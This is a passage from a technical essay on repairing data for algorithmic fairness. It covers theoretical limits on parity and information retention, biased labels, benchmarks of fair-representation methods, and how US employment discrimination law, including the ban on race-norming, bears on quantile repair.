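The parity gap |a₁ − a₀| cannot exceed the total variation distance between the groups' altered features, so a producer can put that distance into the formula to get a minimum that applies to every user. On Adult, a total variation distance of 0.075 gives a minimum sum of 12.2%.

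Zhao and Gordon tested the tradeoff by training a network to predict income while an auditor tried to recover sex from its last hidden layer. They gradually increased the weight on defeating the auditor. The last column below shows the formula's result for each measured parity gap.

| Weight | Overall error | Sum of error rates | Parity gap (points) | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 | 0.8% |
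| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 | 16.9% |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and added less than one percentage point of overall error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points and hardly changed the gap. The theorem doesn't explain this increase, since the minimum rose by only 0.4 points. The heavy weight may have made the network train badly.

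Zhao and Gordon also prove that similar feature distributions help equalise the two groups' error rates if labels are nearly predictable and the same rule is nearly optimal for both groups. On the Adult dataset, the auditor had little effect on the difference between men's and women's error rates, which was 11.5 percentage points without it and between 10.6 and 11.6 with it.

### How many bits can survive

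The minimum error depends on the label, so it differs between tasks. A limit based on mutual information applies to the whole record X rather than one label. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify X, and H(X|S) is the average number still needed once the group S is known. If a transformation takes only X as input and removes all information about S, its output can retain at most H(X|S) bits of information about X.

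*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, derives this from the identity

I(X̃; X) = I(X̃; S) + I(X̃; X | S) − I(X̃; S | X).

Complete removal makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is also zero, because the transformation takes only X as input, so its output can depend on S only through X. The middle term cannot exceed H(X|S).

For partial removal, the same identity shows that a producer who keeps u bits about X must reveal at least u − H(X|S) bits about S. The least possible leakage is at most u × I(X; S)/H(X), because a producer can achieve this by releasing each record unchanged with probability u/H(X) and otherwise releasing a blank. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call the curve of least leakage the erasure funnel.

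Suppose a dataset has four equally likely records, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the first bit is the group S. H(X) is 2 bits and H(X|S) is 1 bit. Releasing only the second bit hides the group and keeps 1 bit, which is the most that any full repair could keep. To keep 1.5 bits, the producer must reveal at least 0.5 bits about S. It can reach that minimum by releasing the second bit of every record and the first bit of a random half. Releasing a random three quarters of the records whole would also keep 1.5 bits, but it would reveal 0.75 bits about S.

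### When the limit is reachable

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues make five assumptions:

- The transformation sees only X.
- The number of possible records is finite.
- The number of groups is finite.
- No record occurs in more than one group.
- There are more possible records than groups.

The fourth assumption means that X reveals S with certainty. This may be realistic for long lists of numbers that represent texts, but it is false for the invented bank, where every row contains both women and men.

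Under these assumptions, the limit is easy to reach if the groups have the same set of probabilities attached to different records. The producer matches each group's records one to one with a common set of codes. When the probabilities differ, one-to-one matching cannot reach the limit, but a randomised transformation can, although Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state that the limit is then out of reach. Suppose one group's two records have probabilities of 50% and 50%, and the other's have 25% and 75%. Three codes with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50% are enough. In the first group, the first record receives either of the first two codes with equal probability, and the second receives the third. In the second group, the first record receives the first code, and the second receives the second code with probability 1/3 or the third with probability 2/3. The codes then hide the group, and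 anyone who knows both the group and the code can recover the record, so all H(X|S) bits survive. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, prove that the limit can be reached whenever X determines S.

In experiments on artificial data, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' method reached the limit when the groups' probabilities matched. When they did not match, it still removed the group but kept less information. Linear methods, including LEACE, kept a lot of information but revealed the group. Two earlier nonlinear methods hid the group but lost much of the other information. The researchers also removed gender and religion from representations of words and online comments, respectively. Their method revealed less about the group than the competing methods and kept about as much other information as the nonlinear ones. A model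 trained on the altered comments predicted toxicity slightly less well. These results are weaker evidence of complete removal than the theory suggests, because the researchers had to estimate the groups' distributions from samples and measured leakage with trained models.

When X does not determine S, a transformation that uses only X may fall far short of the limit. In the invented bank's file, H(X) is 1.84 bits and the limit, H(X|S), is 1.64 bits, but the best transformation based on occupation and hours alone keeps only 0.86 bits. Full-time repair workers are the only type more common among men, so each code has to mix some of them with another type to hide sex.

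### Transformations that also use S

Letting the transformation use S does not raise the limit, because the last term in the identity, which can then be positive, is subtracted. But using S can let the producer get closer to the limit.

Suppose 80% of women are clerks, 80% of men are repair workers, and occupation is the only feature. A transformation that uses only occupation must remove all information about occupation, because any output that makes someone more likely to be a clerk also makes them more likely to be a woman. A producer who knows each person's sex can do better by releasing the occupation of every male clerk, every female repair worker, and a random quarter of everyone else, and leaving the rest blank.

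| Released value | Women, out of 100 | Men, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 20 | 20 |
| Repair worker | 20 | 20 |
| Blank | 60 | 60 |

The released column is independent of sex and keeps 0.4 bits of information about occupation. Zamani and colleagues prove that 0.4 bits is the maximum for such a file, although H(X|S) is 0.72 bits.

Rassouli and Gündüz find a similar contrast in *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) when a feature and a protected attribute, such as parental income, follow a joint normal distribution. If the transformation uses only the feature, removing all information about the attribute leaves no information about the feature, but if it also uses the attribute, some can be kept.

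The information left after removal can still be useless for a given task. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) therefore calls complete removal nontrivial only if the altered data are independent of S but still depend on the variable that users care about. A file of blanks is independent of S, but it doesn't qualify because it is also independent of that variable.

### The cost of equalized odds

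Differences in base rates do not create a minimum error under equalized odds, because a perfect classifier satisfies it. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, each the same in both groups. Group s then has an acceptance rate of qₛt + (1 − qₛ)f, so the parity gap is

|a₁ − a₀| = |q₁ − q₀| × |t − f|.

With t = 80% and f = 10%, a classifier would accept 31.7% of the men and 17.9% of the women in Adult. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) also prove in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* that the gap between these rates can equal but not exceed the difference in base rates. When the gap equals that difference, the minimum in Zhao and Gordon's theorem is zero.

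To guarantee equalized odds for every user, a producer has to make X̃ independent of S among people with the same label. Zhao and colleagues try to do this by training a separate auditor for each label. This condition does not hide the group completely, since X̃ may predict the label and the label may predict S.

Equalized odds can still reduce accuracy when predictions are imperfect. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) describes the best possible tradeoff between a predictor's information about the label, I(Ŷ; Y), and its departure from equalized odds, I(Ŷ; S | Y). If users may choose between predictors by a coin toss and record the result, the frontier is concave, so each further reduction in the departure loses at least as much information about the label as an earlier reduction of the same size.

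Xu also proves that a strict tradeoff exists under certain conditions. If X is independent of S among people with the same label, and every combination of group and label is possible, then no predictor that satisfies equalized odds can do better than the best predictor that ignores S. If knowing S would improve predictions, a predictor can gain that improvement only by violating equalized odds. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they exclude cases such as Y = S, in which a perfect predictor uses S and still satisfies equalized odds.

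In Xu's experiments, the loss of utility depended heavily on the data. On a bank marketing dataset, large reductions in the departure caused little loss, but the last small reductions caused a lot. On Adult and COMPAS, the loss was low throughout. These results describe classifiers trained for known labels. A producer who wants the guarantee to cover every possible user has to meet a stricter requirement.

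### When the recorded labels are wrong

All these error rates count a prediction as wrong if it disagrees with the recorded label. If the records are biased against one group, repair can lower accuracy on the recorded labels and raise it on the true outcomes.

In the earlier lender example, 200 women score 40 or 50, 200 men score 60 or 70, and the higher-scoring half of each sex repaid. If the lender's file wrongly lists 60 of the 100 women who repaid as defaulters, the recorded repayment rate among women who scored 50 is 40%, so the model that is most accurate on those records rejects all women. Adding 10 points to each woman's score and subtracting 10 from each man's gives everyone who actually repaid a score of 60, where the recorded repayment rate is 70%. A model trained on the repaired scores and the same uncorrected records accepts exactly the people who repaid.

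| Data | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 90% | 75% |
| Repaired scores | 85% | 100% |

The recorded base rates are 20% for women and 50% for men, so Zhao and Gordon's minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates is 30%. The repaired model's recorded error rates are 30% and 0%, which add up to exactly that minimum, but every one of these errors comes from a wrong label in the file.

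In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study when fairness constraints correct biased labels in this way. They constrain a model's training instead of repairing features, and they let the model use S. They assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and that its predictions are wrong at random, with the same probability δ in both groups. In the disadvantaged group, the file then records each person whose true outcome is positive as negative with probability ν, regardless of their features.

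With unlimited data, a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, recovers the best classifier under certain conditions. If no records are missing, these reduce to

2π₀ν(1 − δ) < 1 − 2δ,

where π₀ is the disadvantaged group's share of the data. With groups of equal size and δ = 0.1, the constraint works until the file mislabels 89% of the disadvantaged group's positives. Ordinary training starts to reject everyone in that group at 44%.

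The method works because random mislabelling doesn't change the best classifier's true positive rate among the positives that remain. A model that rejected the whole disadvantaged group would have to reject the whole advantaged group too, which would add many errors. Equalized odds fails under this mislabelling because the best classifier accepts many people wrongly labelled negative, and they count as false positives in only one group.

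Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity, but their example removes half of the disadvantaged group's positive records. The best classifier would then accept a third of that group's remaining records instead of half, so it would no longer satisfy parity on the training data. Mislabelling alone does not change anyone's features or the rates at which a classifier accepts each group. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive separate conditions for demographic parity. When no records are missing, these conditions reduce to the same inequality as for equal opportunity. Demographic parity matters most for repair because full repair guarantees it.

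*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) explains how biased labels affect a model that does not receive S. Suppose past assessors scored men one point too high relative to women. A model trained on their scores reproduces this error to the extent that its features predict sex. If the features imply an 80% chance of "man" for the male version of an application and 30% for the female version, the model reproduces half a point of the bias. If the features contain no information about sex, it reproduces none, though it can still have biases that do not come from the labels.

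### Experiments with biased labels

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments in which the researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. This mislabelling harmed fairness much more than reducing the number of records from that group, and even weak mislabelling had a sizable effect.

Testing whether a fairness method corrects the problem requires a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. *ABCFair* (2024) used one such dataset on school performance and trained models on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased test labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best tradeoff on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is direct evidence that a benchmark can rank methods in the wrong order, but it comes from a single dataset.

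*How to be fair?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Wick and co-authors added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and compared six models. Their results supported the claim that fairness need not reduce accuracy on unbiased data. But when they made the training sample unrepresentative instead of changing its labels, every fairness method failed except one, which measured fairness on a separate, unbiased sample without labels.

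Biased labels can also make a fairness score misleading. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline regions in images. When the researchers raised label corruption from 50% to 75% on photographs of faces, the performance gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, but the gap measured against clean labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. Reducing the measured gap could therefore increase the real one.

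### When repair does not correct the labels

The argument from biased labels is strongest when the groups' true base rates are equal. If those rates differ, Zhao and Gordon's theorem also applies to the true outcomes, so a predictor that satisfies parity can't predict them perfectly either. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal rates for some alleged crimes, where arrest rates differ widely between groups that offend at similar rates, but no comparable evidence justifies the assumption for every dataset.

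The pattern of mislabelling also matters. If managers underrate only the women who work in male-dominated occupations, the labels misrepresent which women perform well. Quantile repair doesn't change a woman's rank among women or her recorded label, so a model trained on the repaired data can learn the same mistake. Group size matters too. If women were 80% of the lender's borrowers and the file mislabelled 70% of the women who repaid, the recorded repayment rate at the repaired score of 60 would be 44%, and the model would reject everyone, including the men who repaid.

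The recorded data alone cannot show whether repair corrects an error or creates one. Suppose another lender has the same file, but its labels are accurate, so only 40 of the 100 women who scored 50 repaid. The same repair would again lower recorded accuracy from 90% to 85%, but this time true accuracy would fall by the same amount.

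## Using repaired data for unknown tasks and new populations

A bank that wants equal acceptance rates from a single model can add a fairness constraint when it trains the model, or it can train the model normally and then set a different cut-off for each group, which is called output adjustment. Neither option requires repairing the data, so repair is worth doing only if it has some advantage over them.

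### When the task is known

In theory, repair cannot do better than the best decision rule that uses the original features and S. If g is the repair and h is a classifier trained on the repaired features, the decision h(g(X, S)) is itself a rule that uses X and S, so some rule on the original data can match any combination of accuracy and fairness that a user gets from the repaired data. In the invented bank's original file, the best rule with equal acceptance rates is wrong for 34% of borrowers, while the best rule on the repaired file is wrong for 36%. Repair could still give better results in practice if it made a good rule easier to learn from limited data.

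The largest test of output adjustment found no such advantage for the methods it covered. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly ACS tasks with race as the protected attribute. The 1,000 models for each ACS task included ordinary models, models trained with one of three methods that constrain training, and models that used linear decorrelation or Zemel's prototypes to alter the features. The researchers then reset every model's cut-offs to maximise accuracy, picked the most accurate model, and adjusted its cut-offs for each racial group to meet increasingly strict limits on departures from equalized odds. At every limit, this model matched or beat all the others on accuracy.

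Many earlier papers reported improvements over output adjustment, which Cruz and Hardt trace to two errors. The papers required output adjustment to equalise error rates exactly but allowed the competing methods to leave a gap, and they compared methods built on underlying models of different quality.

Both methods that alter features had poor tradeoffs on all the ACS tasks. Prototypes could bring the gap close to zero, but accuracy fell steeply when they did. The test was somewhat unfavourable to both methods, because it measured equalized odds, which hiding S does not ensure. The test also left out quantile repair and optimal transport.

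*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, July 2026), a benchmark that did include quantile repair, applied eight fairness methods to synthetic data, meaning artificial records drawn from a statistical model of real ones, with enough noise to satisfy differential privacy. It used synthetic versions of data from Adult, COMPAS, the ACS and a simulator, at 12 levels of privacy, and tested the resulting models on real records.

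- The disparate impact remover made little difference to fairness, and sometimes made both fairness and accuracy slightly worse.
- Reweighting the records reduced gaps in acceptance rates more reliably, with a moderate loss of accuracy.
- Prototypes removed nearly all of the gap but lost much more accuracy. On COMPAS they occasionally left only one label to predict, so training failed.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi blame the remover's result on their uniform data preparation, which did not meet the remover's assumptions. They coded unordered categories such as occupation as whole numbers, but quantile repair needs values with a meaningful order. They also deleted Adult's numerical columns for education, capital gains and capital losses. The result shows what can happen when someone applies the standard software without adapting the data, but not how well quantile repair works on suitable columns.

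The types of method were compared by scoring each result on its distance from perfect accuracy and a zero gap. The better of two output adjustments beat the best method that alters or reweights data in 72.8% of comparisons, and the best method that constrains training in 79.2%. The average advantages were small, at 0.02 and 0.03 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Releasing data once

Output adjustment requires control over the final decision, and group-specific cut-offs require knowing each applicant's S. Repair has an advantage over these alternatives when a company sells or shares its data, because the company has no control over what buyers do with their models and may not even know what they want to predict.

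In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) add a regulator alongside the data producer and data user to check that the result is fair. The producer, such as a credit bureau, doesn't need the labels, which may be the user's own loan records. McNamara and colleagues also advise against changing labels, because a user has little reason to predict an altered label.

The producer can give the regulator a limit on the parity gap of every possible decision rule, calculated from the lowest possible BER. This is the total variation limit from earlier, which says little about the disparate impact ratio when a rule accepts very few people. McNamara and colleagues therefore prove a separate limit for the ratio. Let η be the highest probability of S = 1 for any altered record, and let π₀ and π₁ be the groups' shares of the population. If group 1 has the higher acceptance rate,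 then

ratio ≥ π₁(1 − η) / (π₀η).

With groups of equal size and η = 0.55, the ratio is at least 0.82, no matter how selective the rule is. In the invented bank's original file, 70 of the 90 full-time repair workers are men, so the guaranteed minimum is only 0.29. A lender that accepts only these workers has exactly this ratio. One rare type of record found almost entirely among men can make the guarantee worthless. Random repair can easily have this problem because it leaves some records untouched.

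Users also get guarantees, which depend on how far the records move. The guarantees apply to any decision rule whose acceptance probabilities for two records differ by no more than the distance between the records, which excludes rules with a sharp cut-off, such as accepting everyone above a certain score. For any label, applying such a rule to the altered records increases its average error by at most the average distance moved. Error here is the difference between the acceptance probability and the true probability of a positive label. Similar people also mostly still get similar decisions. If at most 5% of records move further than ε, the difference in acceptance probability exceeds the original distance by more than 2ε for at most 10% of pairs of people.

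### The cost of mistrust

McNamara and colleagues also ask how much a society loses by giving users only altered data instead of trusting them with the originals. They judge a decision rule by

(error in predicting Y) − w × (error when used to guess S),

where w is the weight on fairness and a lower total is better. The cost of mistrust is the best total anyone can reach with the altered data minus the best total with the original data.

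The invented bank is an example if all errors count equally. With w = 0, a trusted user of the original file reaches an error of 31% and a user of the repaired file 36%, so mistrust adds 5 percentage points. With w = 0.25, the totals are 22.25% and 23.5%, a difference of 1.25 points. With w = 0.5, both users do best by accepting everyone, so mistrust makes no difference. Repair therefore does the most harm to the user's results when the user cares little about fairness, which is also when the producer has the most reason to insist on it.

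The cost is at most (K_Y + wK_S) times the average distance moved, where K_Y and K_S limit how quickly the probabilities of Y = 1 and S = 1 change between nearby records. A low cost does not show that the data hide S. For example, the cost is zero if the producer replaces each record with a unique code, but the user can still do everything that was possible before, including discriminate.

McNamara and colleagues tested the arrangement on Adult and COMPAS with a neural network trained, without the labels, to hide S while changing the records as little as possible. As they increased the weight on hiding S, both measures of group fairness improved and the records changed more. Errors in predicting the label rose only slightly, and less on Adult than on COMPAS. The theorems assume the best possible auditor, but the experiments used trained auditors, so the measured limits could be too optimistic.

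### When the population changes

Every guarantee so far assumes that future records come from the population on which the producer designed the repair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that an assumption like this is necessary, because no transformation can guarantee demographic parity for every population unless it makes everyone's data identical.

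The proof starts from the fact that if the altered data differ between people, some classifier accepts some people and rejects others. In a population where that classifier accepts every applicant from one group and rejects every applicant from the other, the parity gap is 100 percentage points.

Less extreme changes also break parity. The repair of the invented bank's data relabels 37.5% of the female part-time clerks and 25% of the women in each of the two middle rows as full-time repair workers. It moves 25 of the 70 male full-time repair workers in the other direction. Suppose the bank applies the same repair at new branches, where a lending rule accepts only people recorded as full-time repair workers.

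| Applicants | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 women and 100 men | 45% | 45% |
| 80 women and 37 men, with the original mix of jobs for each sex | 45% | 45% |
| 100 women with the men's original mix of jobs, and 100 men | 79% | 45% |

At the branch in the last row, women and men do the same jobs, so the unaltered data would have led to a 70% acceptance rate for both, but the outdated repair creates a gap of 34 percentage points.

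As the middle row shows, a change in group sizes does not by itself break demographic parity. Demographic parity compares the rates within each group, so it still holds as long as each group's features keep the same distribution. Lechner and colleagues suggest otherwise, with an example in which a producer designs a transformation on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch then receives 80 and 37 applicants.

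The size of the change matters too. If women's features shift by a total variation distance of t₀ and men's by t₁, the parity gap of any rule can grow by at most t₀ + t₁, because neither group's acceptance rate can change by more than its features did. In the last row of the table, t₀ is 0.5 and t₁ is zero, so the gap could have been as large as 50 points. The impossibility result allows for arbitrarily large changes, but a producer who expects only small ones can still promise approximate parity. Lechner and colleagues accept that a producer who serves a known, stable population can promise exact parity.

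Even high-confidence guarantees can fail on a new population. FRG, the 2025 method of Luo and colleagues, allows for the producer's sample being unrepresentative by chance, but it still assumes that new people come from the same population. A change in the features or in group membership can invalidate the guarantee, but a change in the labels or their relationship to the features does not, because demographic parity does not depend on them.

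### Equalized odds for more than one task

Equalized odds is harder to promise, even for a fixed population, because it depends on the label. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks with different labels, at least one of which has unequal base rates. They prove that no altered dataset can allow perfect predictions of both labels and also ensure that every classifier satisfies equalized odds on both tasks. (There is a trivial exception, when one label is simply the reverse of the other.)

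Suppose 40% of women and 60% of men repay their loans, and half of each sex buys insurance, whether or not they repay. If the released data predict both outcomes perfectly, an insurer could make offers only to people who will repay. Among those who would buy insurance, 40% of the women and 60% of the men would get an offer, which violates equalized odds. To prevent this, the producer would have to remove information that a lender needs.

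An insurer that only wanted accurate predictions would have offered insurance to everyone who wanted it, and would have satisfied equalized odds. The theorem matters when users might discriminate deliberately or use the data carelessly. But Lechner and colleagues show that it is also hard to protect against users who only want accuracy, because the same feature can make their best model fairer when combined with some features and less fair when combined with others. A producer therefore cannot judge features one at a time.

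Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, reply that approximate guarantees are possible when the population does not change. For data that nearly hide S and predict the user's label well, they calculate the largest possible gaps in acceptance rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and three measures of calibration (whether a score means the same thing in each group). If the data hid S completely and predicted the label perfectly, which is possible only when base rates are equal, all these gaps would be zero apart from sampling error.

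The producer can't check in advance how well the data will predict an unknown label. Shen and colleagues argue that this matters little, because nobody is likely to use a model that predicts badly. But their results on Adult show how good the predictions must be before the guarantees become useful. Without using income labels, they trained one network only to preserve information about the records and another to hide sex as well.

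| Gap between women and men, in percentage points | Without hiding sex | With sex hidden | Guaranteed maximum with sex hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rates | 17.7 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| True positive rates | 9.6 | 3.8 | 100 |
| False positive rates | 10.8 | 1.0 | 52.6 |

All the measured gaps fell, but a guaranteed maximum of 100 points is uninformative because no gap can be larger. Hiding sex also lowered balanced accuracy (1 minus the BER) in predicting income from 81% to 68%. Even the 14.6-point limit on the gap in acceptance rates is only as reliable as the trained auditor it is based on.

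Results were much better on photographs of objects whose colour, shape, size and background were independent of each other. With the object's colour hidden, an auditor trying to predict it scored 51%, close to chance, while balanced accuracy for the other three attributes ranged from 85% to 96%. One altered dataset can therefore work well for several unknown tasks if their labels are independent of S.

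### Usefulness on tasks the producer did not train for

A producer can also fail its users by keeping only what is useful for the task it had in mind. Pouget and colleagues point out that most studies of learned transformations use the same label to train and evaluate the transformation. Under such a test, a producer could replace each record with a yes-or-no prediction of that label without lowering the reported scores.

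Their benchmark, TransFair, trains the transformation with one label and tests it on four others. Half of the benchmark uses ACS records of 183,896 working Californians, and S is sex. The other half uses 218,415 records from the Heritage Health dataset of hospital patients, and S is whether the patient is over 60. In the table, agreement is the share of people whose label matches the training label, and the last two columns are for a model trained on unaltered data.

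| Dataset | Label to predict | Agreement | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Income above $50,000 (training label) | 100% | 80.0% | 6.5 |
| ACS | Earnings from work | 86.3% | 84.2% | 6.6 |
| ACS | Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 80.1% | 5.5 |
| ACS | Commuting time | 59.3% | 72.7% | 6.6 |
| ACS | Weeks worked | 54.5% | 82.1% | 5.4 |
| Health | Charlson index, a measure of serious illness, above zero (training label) | 100% | 75.1% | 35.8 |
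| Health | Metabolic conditions | 70.3% | 78.4% | 39.4 |
| Health | Neurological conditions | 63.3% | 81.4% | 24.2 |
| Health | Joint and spine conditions | 61.9% | 79.4% | 17.4 |
| Health | Miscellaneous conditions | 50.0% | 78.4% | 20.1 |

Pouget and colleagues treat 50% agreement between two labels as a sign that they are unrelated, although this is exactly true only if at least one of the labels is evenly split.

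Pouget and colleagues tested five methods: FARE (the decision-tree method of Jovanović and colleagues), sIPM-LFR, CVIB, FCRL and FNF. All five worked reasonably well on closely related labels, such as earnings from work, but significantly worse on weakly related ones, such as weeks worked. On the health data, some altered datasets led to larger parity gaps than the unaltered data. These were serious failures, because the unaltered gaps for the four new health labels were already between 17 and 39 points. They report the losses as tradeoff curves and do not give a single figure for each method.

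The new tasks were feasible, since FARE reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness on each one when the researchers trained it directly on that task's label. The advantage of training on the new label instead of the original generally grew as the two labels became less related. The ranking of methods also changed between tasks. FARE did best overall on the training labels, but sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on others, such as commuting time.

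One possible remedy is to train the transformation to preserve the whole record instead of one label. This made FARE much better on weakly related labels and worse on closely related ones. It helped sIPM-LFR and CVIB a little on some tasks but not enough on others, including miscellaneous conditions. FARE's main attraction is its limit on what any auditor can achieve, but preserving more of each record can require more than 200 cells, and the researchers generally could not calculate the limit beyond that number.

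TransFair did not test quantile repair or optimal transport. Those methods never use Y, so they cannot favour one label over another in this way, but they can still destroy information that a particular user needs. The benchmark also covers only two datasets, one fairness criterion (demographic parity), and one small type of neural network as the user's model.

Luo and colleagues later ran a smaller test of the same kind. Using the Heritage Health data with gender as S, they compared FRG with six other methods on predicting patients' ages, a label none of them had used in training. Three of the other methods broke the chosen limit on the parity gap more often than they had when predicting the Charlson index. FRG, which had trained without any labels, stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time. Three methods that had trained on the Charlson index, including FARE, had the lowest AUCs.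 On Adult and the original health task, giving FRG the label brought a negligible improvement, so a producer who ignored the label lost little in these tests.

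## Needing the protected attribute, and discrimination law

A data producer can repair features without the label, but rarely without the protected attribute S. Quantile repair ranks people within their own group, so a man and a woman who both scored 500 in the earlier SAT example ended up 187.5 points apart. The woman could have gained those points by reporting that she was a man, and the method would not have detected the false report.

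Feldman and colleagues describe an employer that the law bars from using the protected attribute, S, in hiring decisions, but their repair method has to use S. Other methods need S at different stages.

| When the method needs S | Methods |
|---|---|
| For every new record | Quantile repair, joint repair by optimal transport, linear decorrelation, sequential repair, Calmon and colleagues' random mapping, GANSan, fair data adaptation, Sohn and colleagues' transformation |
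| Only during fitting | LEACE, SPLICE, Fair Mapping, and Capuchin and CausalPre, which alter only the training data |
| Never | Random noise under differential privacy |

Altering features without using the protected attribute S can destroy more information than altering them with it. In the earlier file, hiding sex without using S meant erasing occupation completely. A producer who wants to use S but does not have it must ask people for it or estimate it. Wrong estimates weaken the repair, as they did for archives without group labels.

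### Griggs and Ricci

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from treating people differently because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment. The Supreme Court extended the Act to disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts the case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Duke Power required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black applicants disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled that the company had broken the law.

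Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defense succeeds, the worker wins if the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A disparate impact ratio below 0.8 is therefore not illegal in itself.

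A worker can hardly demand repaired data as such an alternative if the repair would itself be disparate treatment. Repaired data might otherwise seem to qualify, since the employer could keep the same kind of model and train it on different features.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned the firefighters' exams that Feldman and colleagues later used as a dataset. New Haven threw out the results because white candidates had done better and it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. Before taking such a step, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven did not have one. By the same reasoning, a low ratio in an employer's data cannot by itself justify altering applicants' records by race. The employer would also need evidence that its selection method was not job-related,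 or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

### Adjusting test scores by group

In the 1980s the US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer job applicants to employers. Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. To remove the disparity, the Service converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group, a practice known as race-norming. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each group, the average white score puts a white applicant at the 50th percentile and a Black applicant at the 84th.

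Congress banned race-norming in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l) (2011)). When selecting or referring candidates for jobs or promotion, those covered by the Act may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs for them or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

The first step of quantile repair, Fₛ(X), is race-norming. The second step, G⁻¹, applies the same increasing function to everyone, so it does not change the ranking. An employer who hires from the top down would choose the same people from fully repaired scores as from race-normed ones, apart from ties. On a plain reading, the ban therefore covers quantile repair of employment test scores by race or sex. It also covers partial repair, because any repair level above 0 still adjusts scores by group.

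Feldman and colleagues could lawfully repair the New Haven scores for an experiment, but a city that promoted firefighters on the repaired scores would be rescoring the exam by race, which Title VII prohibits. The majority in *Ricci* relied on this prohibition. It reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it also may not take the larger step of discarding the test to get a better racial balance, unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

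The provision has no exception for a test that underrates one group, even if adjusting the scores would make the test more accurate. It does not cover loans, university admissions or bail, and it does not mention age. It is unclear whether a "test" includes a column such as years of experience, or a score that a model calculates from many columns. Even if such columns are not tests, an employer who repairs them by race still faces the next subsection, under which race may not be a motivating factor in an employment practice.

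### Using S only in training

Many researchers try to stay within the law by using S to train a model but withholding it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call these methods disparate learning processes. They accept that the approach fits *Ricci* in one respect. The Court objected to New Haven's changing course after candidates had taken the exam, but it left employers free to consider beforehand how to make a test fair to everyone. Training a model in advance and applying one rule to every applicant resembles designing a test, a point on which the paper cites the law professor Pauline Kim.

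They object that a model without S ends up treating people according to which group they resemble. In their simulation of 2,000 job applicants, women averaged about 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. Past employers had hired on experience alone. A method that penalises unequal hiring rates during training nearly equalised them, but it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the experience-only rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience to be hired under that rule.

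Repair methods that need S only during fitting can do the same. LEACE relies on predicted sex, so it can assign different repaired values for experience to two women who have equal experience but different hair. If the columns reveal sex completely, withholding S achieves nothing, because a flexible enough model can infer S from X and apply any rule that uses it. Lipton and colleagues add that developers could improve their results by collecting columns that predict the group but have nothing to do with the job.

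The researchers also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Women and men had nearly equal admission rates, so they created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other columns predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59.

| Method | Women's admission rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.714 |
| S used only in training | 0.776 |
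| Separate cut-offs, same accuracy as the row above | 0.783 |
| Separate cut-offs, accuracy less than 1% lower | About 1 |

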